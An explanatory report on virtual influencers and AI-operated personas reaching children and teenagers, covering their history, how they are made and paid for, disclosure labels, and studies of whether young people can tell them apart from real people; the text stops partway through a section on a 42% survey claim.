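# Virtual influencers and AI-operated personas aimed at young audiences

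## What virtual influencers and AI characters are

A virtual influencer is a social media personality with an invented, computer-generated body. The character has a name, an age, a home town and an account on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The operator, the person or company that controls the persona and is responsible for it, uses the account to publish pictures of the character's days out, comment on the news and recommend products, much as a human influencer would. Some operators write all the text themselves, while others use a language model, a program that generates text in response to written input. A persona is AI-operated when a language model writes its posts or replies and they go out without a person approving each one. An AI character is an AI-operated persona that holds one-to-one conversations with users, often in the same apps where influencers post.

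In a Google survey of people aged 14 to 44, 57% had watched a virtual influencer or a VTuber (an entertainer who performs behind an animated avatar) in the past year, according to a trends report YouTube published in May 2025. Because that figure combines teenagers with adults, it is weak evidence about teenagers in particular.

### Competing definitions

*Virtual influencers* (Audrezet, Koles and colleagues, 2025), the introduction to a special issue of a business journal, defines a virtual influencer as a digital persona that is created with computer graphics or AI, is managed by a third party, and presents itself in the first person, as social media influencers do. This first-person presentation distinguishes virtual influencers from mascots such as a cartoon tiger on a cereal box, because they are presented as having friends, moods and weekend plans. To write the definition, Audrezet,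 Koles and colleagues collected the terms the issue's contributors used, had ChatGPT draft a definition from the contributors' own, corrected the draft, and sent it back to the contributors for approval. The corrections widened the definition to include animals and inanimate objects as well as human-looking figures.

Researchers disagree about whether only people can run a virtual influencer or software can too. Sungailaitė, Ying and Dikčius (2025), in *Virtual Influencers*, found both views among the eleven papers they compared. They conclude that researchers should distinguish virtual influencers from "AI influencers", because people still mostly direct virtual influencers. The trade press uses the terms differently. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI influencer*, uses "AI influencer" for any persona with a software-made face and voice, and begins their history in 2016, when artists still built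 such faces in 3D software.

"AI influencer" can mean a persona whose images are generated by AI or one whose text is written by AI, so a warning about one kind does not cover the other. Narrower terms avoid this confusion. An AI-generated influencer is a virtual influencer whose images or videos come from generative AI, whoever writes the captions. An AI-operated persona is one whose words come from AI, whatever its face looks like. Lin, Fikry and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers*, a review of 1,676 articles, where they say that the use of AI does not determine whether an influencer is human.

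### How the body is made and who speaks

Some virtual influencers are cartoons. Guggimon, a rabbit that also appears in the video game Fortnite, has 1.3 million Instagram followers, according to Audrezet and colleagues. Landgrebe (2024) notes in *The Rise of Virtual Influencer Marketing* that the German model Noonoouri has worked with Valentino, Versace and Dior, although she looks more like a doll than a woman. Other virtual influencers are realistic 3D models. An artist shapes a digital figure, dresses and lights it, and renders each picture from it. More recently, operators have also been able to describe a scene to an image model, which generates something that passes for a photograph. These groups overlap because "cartoon" only describes how a character looks, and an artist can build a cartoon rabbit in 3D.

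Realism also varies among the human-looking figures. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, an analysis of Instagram data, places them on a spectrum from openly computer-made to photorealistic, and criticizes earlier research for grouping abstract figures with human-looking ones. Viewers can tell without a notice that a talking rabbit is invented, but the appearance of a photorealistic nineteen-year-old gives them no such hint.

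For most of the famous virtual influencers, human staff write the character's story and captions and may answer some comments. A live performer controls a VTuber's avatar. A webcam or motion-capture equipment tracks the performer's face and movements, software moves the avatar to match, and the performer reads the audience's messages and answers on the spot. These answers are contingent replies, meaning they depend on what the user has just said or done. A language model can also produce contingent replies, and it can do so in private, at any hour, for any number of people at once, which no performer can do.

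A character's appearance is a poor guide to whether AI or a person writes its words, since AI may write for a cartoon and a copywriter may write for a photorealistic character.

Mouritzen, Penttinen and Pedersen (2023) sort virtual influencers by appearance in a much-cited 2 × 2 taxonomy. They first name four elements that distinguish virtual influencers from human ones: customization, flexibility, ownership and automation. The taxonomy then combines two scales. Anthropomorphism is the degree to which a figure resembles a human being. The reality–virtuality continuum runs from the physical world, through mixtures of real and computer-made scenery, to a wholly artificial environment. Imma, a human-looking Japanese virtual influencer, is one of the cases that illustrate the taxonomy.

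| | Closer to the physical world | Closer to a virtual world |
|---|---|---|
| **More human-like** | Imma posing beside the rapper Lil Nas X | Imma as a background character in a Sega fighting game |
| **Less human-like** | A cartoon rabbit edited into a street photograph | Guggimon inside Fortnite |

Imma appears twice because its operator can move it along the reality–virtuality scale by putting it somewhere new. Both scales describe things a viewer can see. Automation is one of the four elements but not one of the axes, so a scripted Imma and a machine-run Imma would share a cell. Byun and Ahn (2023), whose typology Sungailaitė and colleagues review, classify virtual influencers by control (human or AI) and disclosure as well as human likeness. These two additional criteria bear more directly on what a young viewer can find out.

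### From Kizuna AI to AI characters

Invented performers existed before Instagram. Hatsune Miku, a Japanese singing-voice program with a cartoon girl as its face, opened for Lady Gaga in 2014. The modern forms date from two debuts in 2016.

On 23 April of that year, an Instagram account began posting pictures of Lil Miquela, a fashionable nineteen-year-old Californian, with no explanation of who or what she was. Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou had created the character, and their Los Angeles company, Brud, ran it. Rumours circulated that a real British model was behind the pictures. Brud did not settle the question until April 2018, when it staged a "hack" in which a rival character seized the account, and a storyline then revealed that both characters were Brud's products. Miquela was the work of a team, which a description cited by Landgrebe lists as content marketers, data analysts, music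 managers, animators and publicists. According to Rijo, Dapper Labs bought Brud in October 2021, and the account changed operators without its followers having to do anything.

Kizuna AI first appeared on 29 November 2016 in a YouTube video from the Tokyo production company Activ8. The character is an anime-style girl who looks about sixteen and is presented as an independent artificial intelligence, but a voice actor spoke her lines. The public learned the actor's name, Nozomi Kasuga, only in April 2020. The videos popularised the phrase "virtual YouTuber", shortened to "VTuber", and by 2020 there were more than 10,000 VTubers.

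The fashion photographer Cameron-James Wilson created the "digital supermodel" Shudu on his own and introduced the character in April 2017. Critics objected to a white man operating a Black female character, a fact that viewers could not learn from pictures of Shudu.

The Clueless, an agency in Barcelona, uses AI-generated images instead of a hand-built model for its virtual influencer Aitana López, whose Instagram account it opened in 2023. *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month* (Llach, 2024) describes a team that meets every week to plan the life of the pink-haired 25-year-old character, including where she will go and what her followers will see. The account had 391,000 followers by June 2026, according to *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026).

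At about the same time, language models began to generate what characters say. Neuro-sama, an animated streamer that drew notice on the video platform Twitch in December 2022, combines a language model with a synthetic voice, so it is actually run by AI, as Kizuna AI only pretended to be. Meta, the owner of Instagram, launched 28 AI characters of its own in September 2023. In July 2024 it opened AI Studio, where anyone in the United States could make a character by choosing a name, a personality and a tone. Meta (2024) listed early examples, including a dog that gives affirmations and a stress ball for bad days at work. Users and Meta share control of these characters, since users design them and Meta supplies the language model. On 10 August 2026 Meta stopped people from making new characters or editing old ones, but existing characters and their chats remain active.

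Luna operates with more autonomy than a persona scripted at weekly writers' meetings. Its developer, Virtuals Protocol, gave it a cryptocurrency wallet and full control of an X account in October 2024. Two months later, according to Audrezet and colleagues, Luna paid another AI agent a dollar's worth of tokens for an image. Virtuals Protocol still built Luna and remains responsible for it.

### Three facts a viewer may not know

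Someone scrolling past any of these accounts may not know three facts, each of which has its own label: that a sponsor paid for the post, that the person in it does not exist, and that a machine is writing the replies.

A sponsorship label is a notice that content is paid advertising, such as "#ad" at the start of a caption. A synthetic label is a notice that the person on screen does not exist or that software generated the picture. According to Rijo, in October 2026 Instagram asked operators to turn on an "AI-generated profile" setting for the whole account, TikTok asked them to put its AI label on individual realistic posts, and YouTube asked them to use an "altered content" setting. All three platforms depend on the operator to act. An automation notice is a notice that a machine is writing the replies.

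Disclosing one of these facts does not disclose the others. A human influencer who takes a fee from a drinks company and keeps quiet about it hides only the payment. In its first two years, Brud hid the fact that Miquela had no body. Even when the influencer is a real person, followers may not know that an AI is writing the messages. AI Studio lets Instagram creators set up an AI that answers private messages and story replies for them and can share links to their favourite brands. Meta labels those responses. Without the label, a fan would know who the creator is but would wrongly believe that the creator was typing. An AI character with a photorealistic face that recommends a shampoo for a fee in a private chat could hide all three facts.

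A notice can also fail to tell people that a character is invented. Aitana López's Instagram profile includes the words "virtual soul" and a link to the agency, which is clear enough to a reader who already knows that such characters exist. Rubén Cruz, the agency's founder, told Llach that a well-known Latin American actor had asked the character out with no idea that it was not real. The story comes from the agency and is good publicity for it, but if it is true, even an adult who works on camera can mistake such a character for a real person.

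Who runs a persona often stays hidden. Lin and colleagues observe that disclosure can cover a persona's commercial motive, its artificial identity or the organisation responsible for it. Sponsorship labels cover the first and synthetic labels the second, but an operator can apply every label correctly and still remain unnamed. Sungailaitė and colleagues note that legal and ethical responsibility falls on the creators, who may escape it if they stay anonymous.

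### Attachment and persuasion

Parasocial interaction is the feeling, while watching a media figure, of being in contact with them. For example, a girl watches a video in which Kizuna AI looks into the camera, waves and asks how everyone is. She says "fine" to the screen, and for a moment it feels like a conversation, even though she knows nobody heard her.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that a viewer keeps from one viewing to the next. In December 2021 the makers of the character Kizuna AI announced that she would go on indefinite hiatus after a last tour, and she did not return until February 2025. A fan who missed her in those three years and sometimes wondered whether she would come back had a parasocial relationship with her. Fans can feel this way without believing the character exists, just as people grieve for characters in novels.

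The bond between a user and a persona is less clearly one-sided when the persona answers. The performer behind an avatar may read a fan's comment aloud, and an AI character responds to every message it gets. But the bond is still unequal, because the biography the user comes to know is invented.

Persuasion knowledge is a person's understanding that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. For example, Aitana López, an AI-generated character, became the face of a sports supplement brand. A viewer with some persuasion knowledge who sees her in gym clothes recognizes that a company is paying for this and wants people to associate its product with her figure. A viewer who also knows that she is generated can infer that the supplement did not produce her muscles. Someone who sees the sponsorship label but misses the synthetic label lacks the information to make that inference.

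### Why age matters

In this report, "children" are people under 13, "teenagers" are 13 to 17, and "young adults" are 18 to about 25. "Minors" covers everyone under 18. These boundaries are rough, but the experience and expectations viewers bring to a persona differ considerably between the groups.

Each label is useful only to someone who already understands a particular idea. "#ad" means little to a child who does not yet see why anybody would pay someone to give friendly advice. To understand a synthetic label, the reader must know that a photograph can show a person who doesn't exist. An automation notice requires a harder idea, that "I missed you" can arrive on a phone without anyone having missed anyone. Children must also be able to read the label, and a six-year-old cannot use a notice that says only "AIGC", TikTok's abbreviation for AI-generated content.

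Teenagers understand most of these ideas, and attachment is probably the greater difficulty for them. They are more likely than younger children to have their own accounts and to exchange private messages, where a persona can reply and no parent is looking. The characters also tend to be an age that teenagers look up to. Kizuna AI appears to be about sixteen, and Miquela is nineteen. A fourteen-year-old may recognise an advertisement and still take it as a tip from a slightly older friend, so a parasocial relationship can work against persuasion knowledge.

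Adults, including young adults, are still not immune, as the actor's message to Aitana López suggests. But applying a finding about twenty-year-olds to nine-year-olds requires a separate argument.

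## How a persona is made, run and paid for

Whatever tools the operator uses, running a persona involves much the same work: inventing the character, making pictures and videos of it, posting them on a schedule and answering the people who respond. A studio that builds its character in 3D needs skilled staff for nearly all of this. With generative AI, making pictures takes much less work, and answering people may need no staff at all.

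### Inventing the character

The work starts with what Rijo calls a character brief, which gives the persona a name, an age, a city, a subject such as fitness or fashion, and a backstory. Rubén Cruz, the founder of The Clueless, told Llach that his team based its brief for Aitana López on the tastes and hobbies that had been popular in recent years. They chose pink hair and an interest in video games because they thought East Asian culture had caught on in Europe. After a month they concluded that "people follow lives, not images", so they gave the character a story.

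The South Korean company Sidus Studio X designed its 3D character Rozy, who is permanently 21, to appeal to Gen Z. Han Yeawon, from the company's public relations department, says in *Act Human* that Rozy had to represent Gen Z, the main users of social media, because there was no point if they could not relate to the character. Most of the team also belongs to Gen Z, and junior staff sometimes approve the images.

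Neither method has much advantage here. A language model can draft a backstory in seconds, but someone still has to pick one.

### Making the pictures

A 3D artist builds the figure once, in a file that fixes details such as the shape of the jaw and the distance between the eyes, so the face stays the same in every picture. The expense comes afterwards, because each new picture needs a pose, clothes, a background and lighting before the computer can render it. Han said that about ten employees work on Rozy's content and that a post takes two to three days on average. That would be 20 to 30 working days per post if all ten did nothing else, which Han did not say. *Forever young, beautiful and scandal-free*, a 2022 CNN report by Yeung and Bae, gives a few hours to a couple of days for one image, both at Sidus, Rozy's studio, and at Lotte Home Shopping, the retailer that owns the virtual influencer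 Lucy. To save work, Sidus may put the character's head on a human model's body, for instance when Rozy has to model clothing.

3D work does not always require a studio. Cameron-James Wilson, who created Shudu alone, told Seamless that he started by making small pictures in DAZ 3D, a program for posing and rendering human figures, and Marvelous Designer, which simulates clothes.

Generative AI can make a new picture in seconds, but the face changes from one picture to the next. An image model asked twice for a 25-year-old woman with pink hair will draw two different women. Operators solve this by adapting the model to a set of reference pictures of one face. A common technique is low-rank adaptation, which adds a small correction to a large model. Each layer of the model contains a large grid of numbers, W. Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts two thin grids, A and B, and the model then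 computes with W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries, while A and B at rank 8 have only 16,000 between them. This makes training cheap enough for one person with a few dozen pictures. The adapted model can then draw that face in any setting the operator describes. A studio that already owns a 3D character can use renders of it as the reference pictures.

Commercial tools let customers build a persona from menus. Higgsfield's *Creator Hub* describes an influencer builder in which a customer picks the character's gender, origin, skin colour, eye colour and age, and can add details such as freckles or scars. The customer then generates the figure, corrects it by typing in changes, and saves it to a library. Higgsfield sells AI image and video software by subscription, and in June 2026 its plans for individuals cost from $9 to $375 a month (Higgsfield, 2026).

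These figures do not allow a direct comparison of the two methods, because Sidus counted staff, while Higgsfield's price covers software but not the customer's time. At The Clueless, generative AI did away with the photo shoot and the wardrobe but not the employees. Llach describes a mix of AI and design experts who finish the pictures in Photoshop, and names two designers and a social media manager. The bigger change is probably at the low end of the market, where someone with no modelling skills can now make a passable character with a cheap subscription.

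### Video and voice

Video takes much more work than still images, since each second needs 24 or more pictures. Sidus and Lotte took from two days to a few weeks to make a video commercial with their 3D characters. Yeung and Bae compare this with commercials starring real people, which can take weeks or months of location scouting, lighting, hair, makeup, catering and editing.

A generative video model can produce a short clip from a still picture and a written description. The weak point is again the face, because errors too small to notice in a photograph become obvious when the face moves. Face-swapping avoids much of this problem. The operator films a real person, and software replaces the face in every frame with the persona's. In October, Angelo (2026) reported in *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers* that an update makes it easier for customers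 to insert their own character into existing videos, so the operator may not have to film anyone. A persona made this way is only partly invented. Its walk and gestures belong to a real person, so natural movement doesn't show that the persona is real.

Activ8 needed an actor to speak Kizuna AI's lines. Operators of newer personas usually synthesise the voice separately from the pictures, according to Rijo. A synthetic voice can read out any text, including replies that nobody wrote in advance.

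### Posting and replying

People at The Clueless hold a weekly planning meeting to choose what followers will see, and Sidus staff make Rozy's pictures themselves. At both companies, someone looks at each picture before it goes out, whichever tools produced it.

Frequent posting can exhaust a creator. The Dutch gamer Jordi van den Bussche, known on YouTube as Kwebbelkop, uploaded a video every day for nine years and gained 15 million subscribers. By then he had back pain and could barely work for ten minutes before becoming exhausted (Tubefilter, 2022). His solution, revealed in 2021, was Bloo, a blue-haired virtual YouTuber that his team created and that now has its own channel. In August 2023 he premiered an AI-driven version of himself. His company was also training virtual YouTubers to mimic specific creators, according to Tubefilter's *The gaming star who’s turning himself into a VTuber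 has premiered* (2023).

MIDiA Research's *How Kwebbelkop AI is pushing the frontiers of generative-AI content creation* describes Kwebbelkop as working towards fully autonomous video. It also cites two Twitch channels, WatchMeForever and ClintStevensAI, that stream AI-generated material around the clock. Nobody can realistically approve each line of such a stream before viewers hear it, so the operator can only set rules beforehand and intervene afterwards.

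Answering followers is a separate job, and it grows with the audience. Rozy's account followed back a 23-year-old fan, Lee Na-kyoung, and sometimes commented on her posts, according to Yeung and Bae. Lee had started following the account because she thought Rozy was a real person. This kind of attention is expensive when staff provide it. If one in a thousand of Aitana López's 391,000 followers wrote on a given day and each reply took a minute, answering them would take about six and a half hours.

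A language model removes the limit. Rijo notes that one may draft both the captions and the replies to private messages. The persona becomes AI-operated if the operator doesn't read each draft before sending it, though followers see the same kind of message either way.

In a chat version of a persona, a language model writes every answer. The operator describes the character's personality and way of talking, and the software gives the model that description as instructions. While Meta's AI Studio was open to new characters, making one took a few minutes of writing and no rendering. The operator approves the description once, and nobody approves the individual answers. Companies can filter answers automatically, and some restrict minors' access.

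### Where the money comes from

Brand deals work as they do for human influencers. A company briefs the operator, the two agree on a number of posts and a fee, and the operator produces the posts. Llach reports that The Clueless earns just over €1,000 per advert with Aitana López, and that the character's total income is usually around €3,000 a month, with a maximum of €10,000. Other outlets have printed monthly figures from €4,000 to about $17,000. Rijo traces them all back to the agency, which sells virtual models and so has a reason to quote its best month, and points out that nobody has audited them.

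Even if the average is correct, €3,000 a month is not much to divide among a team. The character may be worth more to The Clueless as a way to attract clients. Brands have asked the agency for personalised models. It has since created Maia, a "more shy" character, and Lia Z., a singer from Madrid who, the agency says, has a record deal.

Sidus works on a larger scale. Baik Seung-yup, its chief executive, told Yeung and Bae in 2022 that he expected more than two billion won (about $1.52 million) in profit from Rozy alone that year. Lotte expected similar profits from Lucy. Both figures were forecasts by the sellers. Rozy's clients included Chanel and Hermes, as well as a bank and a life insurance firm that wanted a younger image.

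Brands also pay for predictability. Cruz created Aitana after client projects stalled, often because of a problem with the influencer or model. Lee Bo-hyun, a director at Lotte, complained that human television hosts "cost quite a lot" and change as they age, whereas Lucy stays 29.

Operators have several other sources of income. They earn a commission when a follower buys something through an affiliate link. The Clueless posts lingerie pictures of Aitana on Fanvue, a subscription site similar to OnlyFans, so the character advertises an adult product to anyone who follows it for the fitness pictures. Sidus released two singles under Rozy's name, and in 2022 it was preparing a cosmetics brand and a non-fungible token, a tradable digital collectible.

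Some companies generate a satisfied customer instead of building a persona with followers. On 21 June 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into brands that promote products on social media with AI-generated influencers. Its main finding, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026), is that companies are generating posts that look like a real customer's experience without telling viewers that they invented the customer. Unlike Aitana López, such a customer may have no profile to check, which would leave a notice on the advert as the viewer's only clue that the person is not real. A sponsorship label alone would leave the viewer believing that someone tried the product.

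The British consumer group Which?, commenting on the findings, called for companies to be transparent about such content. It also cited its own deepfake test, in which 70% of people failed to identify all the real and fake videos correctly. A single mistake counted as failing, and PYMNTS gives no ages for the people tested.

The companies that sell the tools earn money whether or not a given persona finds an audience. The AI video company Higgsfield does 70% of its business with brands and marketers and had just raised $400 million at a $5.4 billion valuation, according to Journal du Net's *Alex Mashrabov (Higgsfield)* (2026). Its business covers all kinds of AI video, so these figures don't measure the size of the virtual influencer market. Most estimates of that market come from market-research and marketing firms, which benefit from high estimates and seldom explain how they reached them.

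Marketing firms are also the only source for some survey figures. Fortune (2025) reports that more than 80% of Instagram creators use AI tools for their content, but that figure comes from a 2024 survey of 620 influencers by HypeAuditor, which sells influencer analytics. The survey covered influencers in general, so it mainly shows that human influencers use the same software.

### Which accounts grow

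Counts for individual accounts are easier to check because the platforms display them. They vary greatly, and the largest belong to characters backed by a company or a music label.

| Persona | Followers or subscribers | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNMeka, a rapper | more than 10 million on TikTok | 2022 | Yeung and Bae |
| Lu of Magalu, a Brazilian retailer's character | nearly 6 million on Instagram | 2022 | Yeung and Bae |
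| Lil Miquela | more than 3 million on Instagram | 2022 | Yeung and Bae |
| Bloo | 2.7 million on YouTube | October 2025 | Fortune |
| Aitana López | more than 343,000 on Instagram | December 2024 | Llach |
| Rozy | more than 130,000 on Instagram | 2022 | Yeung and Bae |
| Lucy | 78,000 on Instagram | 2022 | Yeung and Bae |

Meta counted more than 200 virtual influencers on its platforms in 2022. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* by Alexandra Lebrecht and colleagues at Imperial College London, found 162 on Instagram that looked human and had more than 100,000 followers each. The two counts used different criteria, but the field does seem to have grown a good deal.

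Lebrecht and colleagues looked for what the successful accounts have in common. They set the threshold at 100,000 followers because operators can easily inflate a smaller account by buying followers. Only five of the accounts were male, too few to compare, so they analysed only the 157 female ones. They classified 143 as photorealistic, meaning that a viewer could take the pictures for photographs, and 14 as "CGI-like", meaning visibly computer-made. They also recorded whether the face, body and story stayed consistent from post to post. A second coder repeated the work for a fifth of the sample, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

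The study measured reach by impressions, the number of times Instagram showed a post. Instagram makes this count public only for videos. The study measured engagement by the like rate, which is likes divided by followers. It then looked closely at the extreme cases, which were 12 videos with more than 20 million impressions, and 8 images and 11 videos with a like rate above 1.0, meaning more likes than followers.

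CGI-like characters made 7 of the 12 videos with the greatest reach, although they were only 9% of the sample. Photorealistic characters, the other 91%, made 9 of the 11 videos with the highest like rates. Lebrecht and colleagues conclude that a visibly artificial look goes with reach and a realistic one with engagement. The evidence for the engagement claim is much weaker, because 9 is slightly fewer than the 10 videos expected from photorealistic characters if realism made no difference. The evidence on reach is also limited, because impressions depend on account size. Most of the widely seen videos came from the accounts with the largest followings, and several of those are older CGI characters that had years to collect followers.

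Videos did better than still images, but Instagram was favouring short videos in its feeds at the time. Half of the most-liked images showed the persona with a person or another virtual character. The most-liked videos more often showed it alone, with its face and upper body close to the camera. About 78% of all the accounts kept a consistent identity. Consistency may be good advice for operators, but the study included no failed accounts, which may have been just as consistent.

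The researchers ran no statistical tests and describe their results as patterns, not causes. They found the accounts through a personal Instagram profile, whose recommendations depended on what its owner had looked at before. They had no information about who was watching.

### How the accounts reach minors

A like rate above 1.0 means that a post has more likes than the account has followers, so some of the likes came from people who did not follow the account, though their ages are unknown. Instagram showed them the post because its recommendation system predicted that they would watch it. Lebrecht and colleagues found that a few of the accounts that passed 20 million impressions had modest followings. An operator can therefore reach teenagers who do not follow the account. For example, a fifteen-year-old who watches workout videos may see a clip of an AI-generated fitness model between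 clips of two real ones.

The operator's intended audience is a poor guide to who sees a post. Lebrecht and colleagues suspect that the exaggerated female bodies in many of the top images are meant for a mostly male audience. Girls can also see these images and may take them as a standard for how they should look.

The intended audience sometimes includes minors from the start. Sidus launched Rozy for Gen Z in 2020. Demographers usually define Gen Z as people born between about 1997 and 2012, so its members were then roughly 8 to 23 years old. They included primary school children, though Han talked about Gen Z as one group and an advertiser who wants "young" customers may do the same.

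Young people also discover virtual influencers through games. Bloo, whose creator became known for gaming videos, had more than 700 million views by October 2025. A child searching for videos of a favourite game can find the channel without looking for a virtual influencer, and may well be watching on a parent's account. Characters also appear inside games, as Guggimon does in Fortnite, where players meet them without opening a social media app.

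Songs by virtual performers can reach people who never see the characters' accounts, so a listener may learn only later, or never, that the singers do not exist. In March 2021 the South Korean developer Pulse9 launched Eternity, a K-pop group of eleven AI-made members. Its debut video drew more than 1.1 million views in about a year, according to Asia News Network's *Rise of never-aging young women in Korea*. Pulse9 then arranged a part for one member in a web comedy. Sidus had similar plans for a virtual pop trio.

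Fans do much of the distribution for virtual YouTubers. Gordon (2021) reported in *Once an oddity of Japan's digital culture, VTubers have become a global hit* that they had spread from Japan to China, South Korea, Indonesia and English-speaking countries, and that brands had taken an interest. Characters also gain audiences from one another. One of the most-liked images in the Instagram study came from a CGI-like character and also showed a far more famous virtual influencer, whose account then liked the post. This gave the famous influencer's followers two chances to discover the lesser-known character.

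Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of these viewers are minors. Instagram gives an account's operator a breakdown of followers by age but does not show it to researchers or parents, and operators have little reason to publish it.

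## Whether children and teenagers can tell

When an operator doesn't label a post, viewers have to work out for themselves whether the person in it exists, whether a company paid for it and whether a machine writes the replies. Researchers have studied for years how minors come to recognise advertising. The evidence on invented people and automated replies is newer and more limited, and much of it comes from surveys and from interviews with small groups.

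### Spotting a person who does not exist

In *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), the British communications regulator Ofcom found that 52% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content. When Ofcom showed them an AI-generated image, 25% of the confident ones failed to identify it as AI-generated. That means about 13 in every 100 teenagers were confident and wrong, and another 39 were confident and right.

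Ofcom's announcement gives no test result for the 48% of teenagers who did not say they were confident. The share of all teenagers who misjudged the image could therefore range from 13%, if every unsure teenager got it right, to 61%, if they all got it wrong. The missing result would also show whether confident teenagers did better than unsure ones. If a quarter of the unsure teenagers also got it wrong, confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

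Younger teenagers were more confident, at 56% of 13- to 15-year-olds compared with 47% of 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Ofcom figures cited by Our Safer Schools (2026), a British online-safety service for schools and parents. Our Safer Schools treats the gap as a sign that the younger group is overconfident. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from these figures, because neither publication reports the image test results by age.

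A single image is also a poor measure of skill, because the result depends heavily on how convincing a fake Ofcom picked. Guessing affects the result too. If the teenagers could answer only "real" or "generated", a group in which half knew the answer and half guessed would fail 25% of the time. And because the picture was generated, a teenager who thinks everything online is fake would pass. A better test would mix real and generated pictures and subtract the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. Someone who flags nine out of ten fakes but also eight out of ten real photographs would score 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, barely better than guessing.

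Judging an image is also different from judging a persona. Ofcom asked about AI-generated content in general, and its announcement does not describe the picture, which may not have shown a person. The question also leaves out characters built in 3D, such as Rozy, whom a 23-year-old fan took for a real woman. However, an account offers more clues than a single picture, such as profile text and past posts.

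Some evidence suggests that young people can spot fakes well when they have a whole profile to judge. When Ofcom showed adults a fake social media profile, 88% of users aged 16 to 24 spotted it, the highest share of any age group, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026). But most people in this age group are adults, and the fake profile was not a virtual influencer, whose operator may have spent years giving it a believable life.

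### The clues children rely on

Ofcom also commissions yearly interviews that show how children try to tell what is real. For *Children's Media Lives*, Revealing Reality interviewed 17 children and teenagers aged 9 to 18 at home between November 2025 and January 2026. Most then kept a media diary for two weeks, and those with smartphones recorded clips of their own scrolling.

All 17 participants had seen AI-generated content. Even those without social media accounts had come across it on YouTube. Many felt able to recognise it, mostly by spotting something impossible. Amira, 15, mentioned pets that jump out of a window and land doing cartwheels. Keeley, 10, looks for "little glitches", such as an animal that disappears. Ben, 18, pays attention to odd body language and facial expressions. Bryony, 18, had seen the notices that TikTok puts under some videos.

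These clues make sense for the videos the children were describing, but they are much less help with virtual influencers. Operators try to show an ordinary life, such as a woman drinking coffee in Barcelona, so there may be nothing impossible to notice. Ben's clue works for video, but he thought a still image could be quite realistic. Revealing Reality also points out that glitches are becoming rarer as the technology improves, so children may be looking for signs that are no longer there.

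Children's confidence that they can spot fakes has a weak basis, because they remember the ones they caught and cannot count the ones they missed. Sam, 17, believed a video of a bear reversing a car until the bear climbed on top of the car and started dancing. Sam would presumably have gone on believing it if the clip had stopped a few seconds earlier. Willow, 13, said she had fallen for a video of rabbits jumping on a trampoline. Keeley worried about the opposite mistake, thinking something real was AI. Ofcom used a single image, which was AI-generated, so it could not have detected that mistake.

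Taylor, 17, who admits to being "quite bad" at telling, often reads the comments to see what other people think. Adults may do something similar. In *Is it real or not*, Thompson, Igarashi and colleagues describe followers of virtual influencers working out together what is real, though the followers' ages are uncertain. Reading the comments probably works better than studying the picture, but it depends on somebody else having noticed first, and an operator can delete comments that point out the persona is artificial.

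All 17 had taken part in earlier rounds of the study, so they had practice discussing what they watch with a researcher and may well be more alert than their classmates.

### Finding out afterwards

Few studies have examined minors' responses to virtual influencers specifically. In one published in 2026, Mouritzen, Pedersen and Jacobsen held four focus groups with a total of 17 adolescents aged 12 to 18, and another four with a total of 16 parents. They recruited people who were easy to reach and paid each participant 15 dollars.

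The adolescents felt uncomfortable and betrayed when virtual influencers did not clearly disclose that they were artificial. The researchers conclude that disclosure protects young people's feelings as well as informing them. The parents were uncertain about the subject and felt unprepared to guide their children.

The participants' sense of betrayal is indirect evidence that at least some of them could not tell unaided what the character was, since a teenager who had known from the start would have little reason to feel betrayed. The study cannot show how common this is, because its 17 participants were a convenience sample, and in a group of four or five, one indignant person can influence how the others respond. It also covers only a first encounter. Teenagers who already follow a virtual influencer and know what it is may feel differently.

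*Like a Human* (Mouritzen, 2024), an earlier account of the same project, reports that the adolescents saw virtual and human influencers as similar in one respect, because human influencers can also be personas altered to suit an audience. On that view, virtual influencers are only somewhat more fake than human ones. Even so, the adolescents were more sceptical of virtual influencers because of their lack of transparency. The groups met before Mouritzen presented these findings in January 2024, so they had not seen what image models can produce now.

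### How well adults do

Adults aren't especially good at telling virtual influencers from human ones, so it would be unfair to expect more of a thirteen-year-old. *Virtual vs human influencers* (Barbe, Darwish and Maricak, 2024), a Northumbria University study, surveyed people on whether influencers were virtual or human and found that they had difficulty telling. Neither the participants' demographics and behaviour nor the characteristics of the photographs made a significant difference. If that is right, there may be no visual cues that a more experienced user could teach a teenager to spot. But the abstract gives no sample size, ages or accuracy rate, and a small survey can easily miss a real difference between age groups.

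In a deepfake test by the consumer group Which?, 70% of people misclassified at least one video, but they may still have judged most individual videos correctly. If everyone had the same chance of judging any one video correctly, 30% of people would get a perfect score on five videos with a 79% chance on each, or on ten videos with an 89% chance. The result does show how hard it is to go through a feed without a single mistake, which is closer to what a young viewer has to do than judging one video.

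The character's style probably matters more than the viewer's age. *Artificial presence, real-life influence*, a 2025 study of young adults, assumes that cartoon characters are clearly recognisable as non-human, while some human-looking ones are almost indistinguishable from real people. The experiment did not establish this, but the assumption fits the Northumbria finding.

### Children under 13

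Most of this evidence does not cover children under 12. Ofcom's image test starts at 13, and the youngest participants in Mouritzen's groups were 12. Revealing Reality interviewed children aged 9 to 12, but about AI-generated content in general, and did not test them on a photorealistic persona. These studies therefore do not show whether a nine-year-old can tell that the woman in a video does not exist.

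Younger children probably do worse on average, because they have to learn that a photograph can show a person who doesn't exist. But some have already learned this at home. Billy, 10, first saw ChatGPT when his stepdad used it to draw their dog as a human. A child who has made a picture like that has the main idea he needs to understand a label that marks content as synthetic, though he may not think of it when he sees a convincing stranger on YouTube.

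### The claim that 42% followed one unknowingly

Articles about virtual influencers often repeat a much more alarming number, that 42% of Gen Z and millennials have followed a computer-generated influencer without knowing it. The figure comes from *Bot or Not* (2019), an infographic by the American media company Fullscreen. The company surveyed 534 people aged 13 to 34 in September and October 2018, through what it calls its TBH Community. The 42% would be about 224 people.

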